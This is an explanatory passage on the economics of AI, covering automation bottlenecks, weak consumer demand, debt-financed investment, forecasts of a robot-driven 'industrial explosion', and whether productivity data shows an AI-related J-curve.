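Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. AI could still be raising productivity without raising earnings. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 5%, competition may force them all to cut prices, so the savings go to customers instead of shareholders.

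*The Beautiful Bottleneck* uses the example of a chain of physiotherapy clinics to show why automating a whole business is slow. The chain replaces its advertising copywriter with ChatGPT, but still needs a marketer to coordinate the work. It then gives the marketer's job to an administrative assistant, who becomes the next bottleneck, and so on until only the physiotherapists are left. The economist Matt Clancy predicts "a billion little bottlenecks" of this kind.

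The number of bottlenecks matters less than whether firms can deal with them at the same time. A million firms could each solve a thousand small problems fairly quickly, unless each has to learn everything for itself. The Economic Innovation Group cites research showing that the most productive firms are pulling further ahead of the rest, which suggests that good methods already spread slowly.

### What the extra productivity is for

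Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, says few economists ask what AI's higher productivity will be for. She thinks growth comes from solving problems that people care about and haven't yet solved, so a technology's capabilities alone don't determine its economic value.

She gives the example of a monastery scribe in 1450, when Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. The scribe might have predicted that printing would become the main source of economic growth, but it now makes up only 0.5% of UK GDP. Electricity generation makes up about 2%. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. People spent most of the savings on other things rather than buying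 20,000 times as much light.

Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while spending moves towards human relationships, trust and handmade goods. This is Baumol's cost disease seen from the customer's side. A shift in spending slows growth only if people turn to things that are hard to automate. Households that saved money on candles and lamp oil could spend it on cars and refrigerators, which factories also learned to make cheaply. Growth can continue if AI leads to new medicines that people want and machines can produce, but it will be much slower if people mostly want more time with a human teacher or nurse.

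### The demand bottleneck

In most growth models, including Jones and Tonetti's, demand automatically keeps up with supply. Rungcharoenkitkul questions this in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026). He argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that is invested, and that AI innovators might then earn too little from a shrinking consumer market. He works at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an umbrella organisation for central banks, and its *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes a model of his with this mechanism.

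In the model, AI can take over a growing share of tasks. Households are either workers or owners of capital, and workers spend a larger share of any extra income. Firms pay for innovation only if they expect future profits to cover the cost. As automation moves income from workers to owners, more income goes into further AI investment and less into consumer goods. Firms that expect a smaller market may then not automate the next task, even though it is technically possible.

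Suppose workers receive 60% of income and spend 95% of it, while owners receive 40% and spend half. Consumers then buy 77% of output. If automation cuts the workers' share of income to 30%, consumers buy 63.5% of output, but their total spending falls only if output grows by less than about 21%. Weak consumer demand therefore limits growth only if innovation becomes unprofitable before output has grown enough to make up for the lost share.

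The model produces four scenarios:

| Scenario | Growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | stays at 2% a year | highest |
| Limited productivity boost | permanently higher by a fixed margin | well above the bottleneck case |
| Transformative AI | keeps accelerating | falls towards zero |
| Demand bottleneck | rises, then falls below 2% | falls, but less than with transformative AI |

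The outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how fast competition reduces those profits and how quickly AI products become obsolete. The BIS says these values are currently uncertain, so the model shows only that demand could stop an explosion.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of AI profits, as valued by the stock market, adds only about 1.6 cents to consumer spending. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) estimates that the top fifth of US earners account for 47–65% of consumer spending, so spending could fall sharply if AI replaced well-paid office workers. But the same figure shows that an economy can function when a minority does most of the buying.

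*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why firms may keep dismissing workers who are also their customers. If ten equal firms share a market and one dismisses workers who would have spent $1 million there, that firm loses only $100,000 of sales but keeps all the savings on wages. More productive AI makes the problem worse in this model, because a firm that automates also takes customers from its rivals.

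Governments and central banks can respond to a slump caused by AI. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find that lower interest rates can turn such a slump into a boom, although AI makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examined models of falling demand and concluded that the conditions for output to shrink are probably too extreme to occur, but that lost wages could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. Wider ownership of capital would help, because workers would regain some of the income they lose to automation.

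Demand could also come from governments. At the height of the Second World War, the US government spent around 40% of GDP on the military. A government that saw AI and robots as essential to national power could pay for new factories long after households had stopped wanting more goods.

### Paying for the machines

Fast growth requires a lot of investment. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an economy's capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of that capital wears out each year. The table shows the share of output the economy has to invest to keep growing at a given rate.

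| Growth per year | Share of output invested | Share if machines are twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 38% | 19% |
| 15% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 88% | 44% |

The United States now invests about a fifth of its output. To grow by 10% a year with today's machines, it would have to invest an extra 18% of output. By comparison, the BIS expects the five largest cloud computing companies to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, which is a little under 2% of US GDP a year. If machines became twice as productive, the United States could achieve the same growth without investing a larger share of its output.

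AI companies are already borrowing to pay for the boom because their investment has outgrown their earnings. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that they finance a rising share of this investment with long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep borrowing off their balance sheets. For example, another company may borrow the money to build a data centre and then lease it to the AI company.

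The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* describes a second study by Rungcharoenkitkul, in which firms compete for a market where a few winners take most of the rewards. Each firm has a reason to invest more than is good for the industry. The more they build, the more productive AI has to become to pay for it. Investment in American canals, British railways and the early internet also outgrew its returns, and each boom ended in a crash.

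A crash would probably delay AI's effects rather than prevent them. Railways kept carrying passengers after their first investors had lost money. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so AI investment would leave less of lasting value than railway investment did, though the buildings and power connections would remain useful.

### How fast factories could multiply

In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that physical production could grow extremely fast once AI can do all cognitive work. At first AI would direct human workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations three times as well run, and that people who lose office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the manual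 workers, and robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In a final stage, extremely small machines would build things almost atom by atom.

The tenfold estimate is the product of three rough guesses, and the threefold gain from better management is the hardest to check. If better management multiplied output by only 1.5, the total gain would be sixfold. Retraining that many office workers would also take time.

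AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure for the robot stage, using US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. A car factory needs steel, and a steel mill needs machinery and electricity. The estimate is that, if labour is free, all these industries could produce more of themselves fast enough to double physical output roughly every year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* says this result holds even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

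For output to double every year, machines have to produce their own value in new machines in about a year. In the economy with capital worth 2.5 years of output, even investing everything would give growth of only 35%, so output would take 2.3 years to double. A robot economy could grow faster because it wouldn't need to build houses, shops or offices for its workers. It would still have to reinvest most of what it made, so demand for the new factories would matter.

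Living things show that physics allows much faster reproduction.

| What multiplies | Time to double |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria with plentiful food | about 20 minutes |
| Baker's yeast | about 90 minutes |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | about 2 days |
| Robot factories, as forecast | about 1 year |
| World robot production, recent trend | about 3 years |
| World's stock of robots, latest doubling | 6 years |

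A reader's comment on *The industrial explosion* adds that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. But organisms are an optimistic comparison for factories, because bacteria grow fastest in a broth that already contains most of the molecules they need, while a factory depends on thousands of suppliers, each with its own machines.

Fast reproduction also ends quickly. If a single bacterium and its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would weigh more than the Earth in less than two days. In Lenski's flasks, growth stops every day when the glucose runs out. Faster division makes the bacteria run out of food sooner, but has little effect on how many bacteria the food can support.

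Factories would run short of several things at different times. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that most parts aren't a constraint, but that the supply of precision reducers, the gears that control a robot's joints, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, around 30 times current output. If production doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about five years. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit by then, but output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open.

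The BIS reports growing shortages of the electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment that AI needs. Before the 2026 conflict in Iran, manufacturers of one type of gas turbine used in natural gas plants already had orders for the next three to five years. The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the largest site's capacity doubled every year, after nine years it would use about as much electricity as the United States does now.

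Davidson and Hadshar's forecast starts only after AI can do all cognitive work, so these shortages don't refute it. AI might then find ways to build power stations and chip factories faster. But the first robot factories would still depend on existing suppliers, so growth is unlikely to reach one doubling a year as soon as the technology exists.

### Productivity so far

US output per hour of work rose by 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*. In that quarter it grew at an annual rate of 0.8%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so both numbers are weak evidence about the trend. The yearly figure is above the 2017–24 average of 2%, but growth had already risen to that average from 0.8% in 2012–17, mostly before firms could use today's language models. Some economists attribute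 half of that earlier acceleration to software and software research and consider it an early effect of AI, although most of that software was not AI in the usual sense.

AI is unlikely to explain much of the recent rise. If firms that produce 22% of output use AI, and it reduces their costs by 3%, national productivity rises by about 0.7%, or a little over 0.2 percentage points a year over three years. The BIS gives a median estimate of about 0.5 points a year for AI's future contribution to TFP growth.

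The BIS also finds that US industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth since late 2024, partly because they hired fewer people. This is consistent with AI replacing some workers, but these industries could also have cut staff for other reasons, such as having hired too many people a few years earlier.

According to a speech published by the BIS (2026), AI has caused a broad investment boom, and optimism about AI has raised share prices, which has encouraged households to spend more. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI and the global economy* that these effects on demand are already large, while the size and timing of any effect on productive capacity remain uncertain. Building data centres can therefore raise GDP before those data centres make anyone else more productive.

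GDP also measures both effects imperfectly. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) says that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge investments, but understate wider productivity gains. Companies often treat the cost of training a model as an expense instead of an investment, so GDP may leave out the lasting asset they have created. Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss some benefits to consumers. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 consultation with an accountant, the customer is better off, but measured spending can fall.

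### Electricity and the productivity J-curve

A technology can have a large effect even if early productivity figures are low. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. To benefit from a new technology, a firm has to retrain staff, reorganise its work and develop new products, and official statistics miss many of these investments.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the business around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten workers are creating something valuable. Two years later the redesign is finished, and all 100 workers make 130 units a day. Measured productivity has risen 44% from its low point, but the real improvement on the old method is 30%. On a chart, the dip and rise look like the letter J. When Brynjolfsson and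 his colleagues corrected for such hidden investments in computer hardware and software, they found that US productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures showed.

Electricity is the best-known precedent. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but by 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power used in American factories. Many early adopters replaced their steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and build cheaper single-storey factories. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5% a year. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David attributed around half of the acceleration in productivity growth to electric motors.

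This precedent is a good reason to doubt that McKinsey's flat earnings figure shows AI doesn't work. It is much weaker support for explosive growth in the next decade, because factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, and US income per person still grew at about 2% a year over the long run. A technology that never becomes very useful would also show low productivity at first, so the early figures can't distinguish a J-curve from a failure.

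Data on individual firms would be more informative. If the J-curve explains the weak results so far, firms that began reorganising around AI in 2024 should now be outperforming similar firms that only bought AI subscriptions. AI may also shorten the delay, since it runs on computers that firms already own and can help with the reorganisation. The software company moved much of its code review to AI within a year, so some firms can reorganise quickly, but factories, hospitals and government offices have far more equipment and rules to change.
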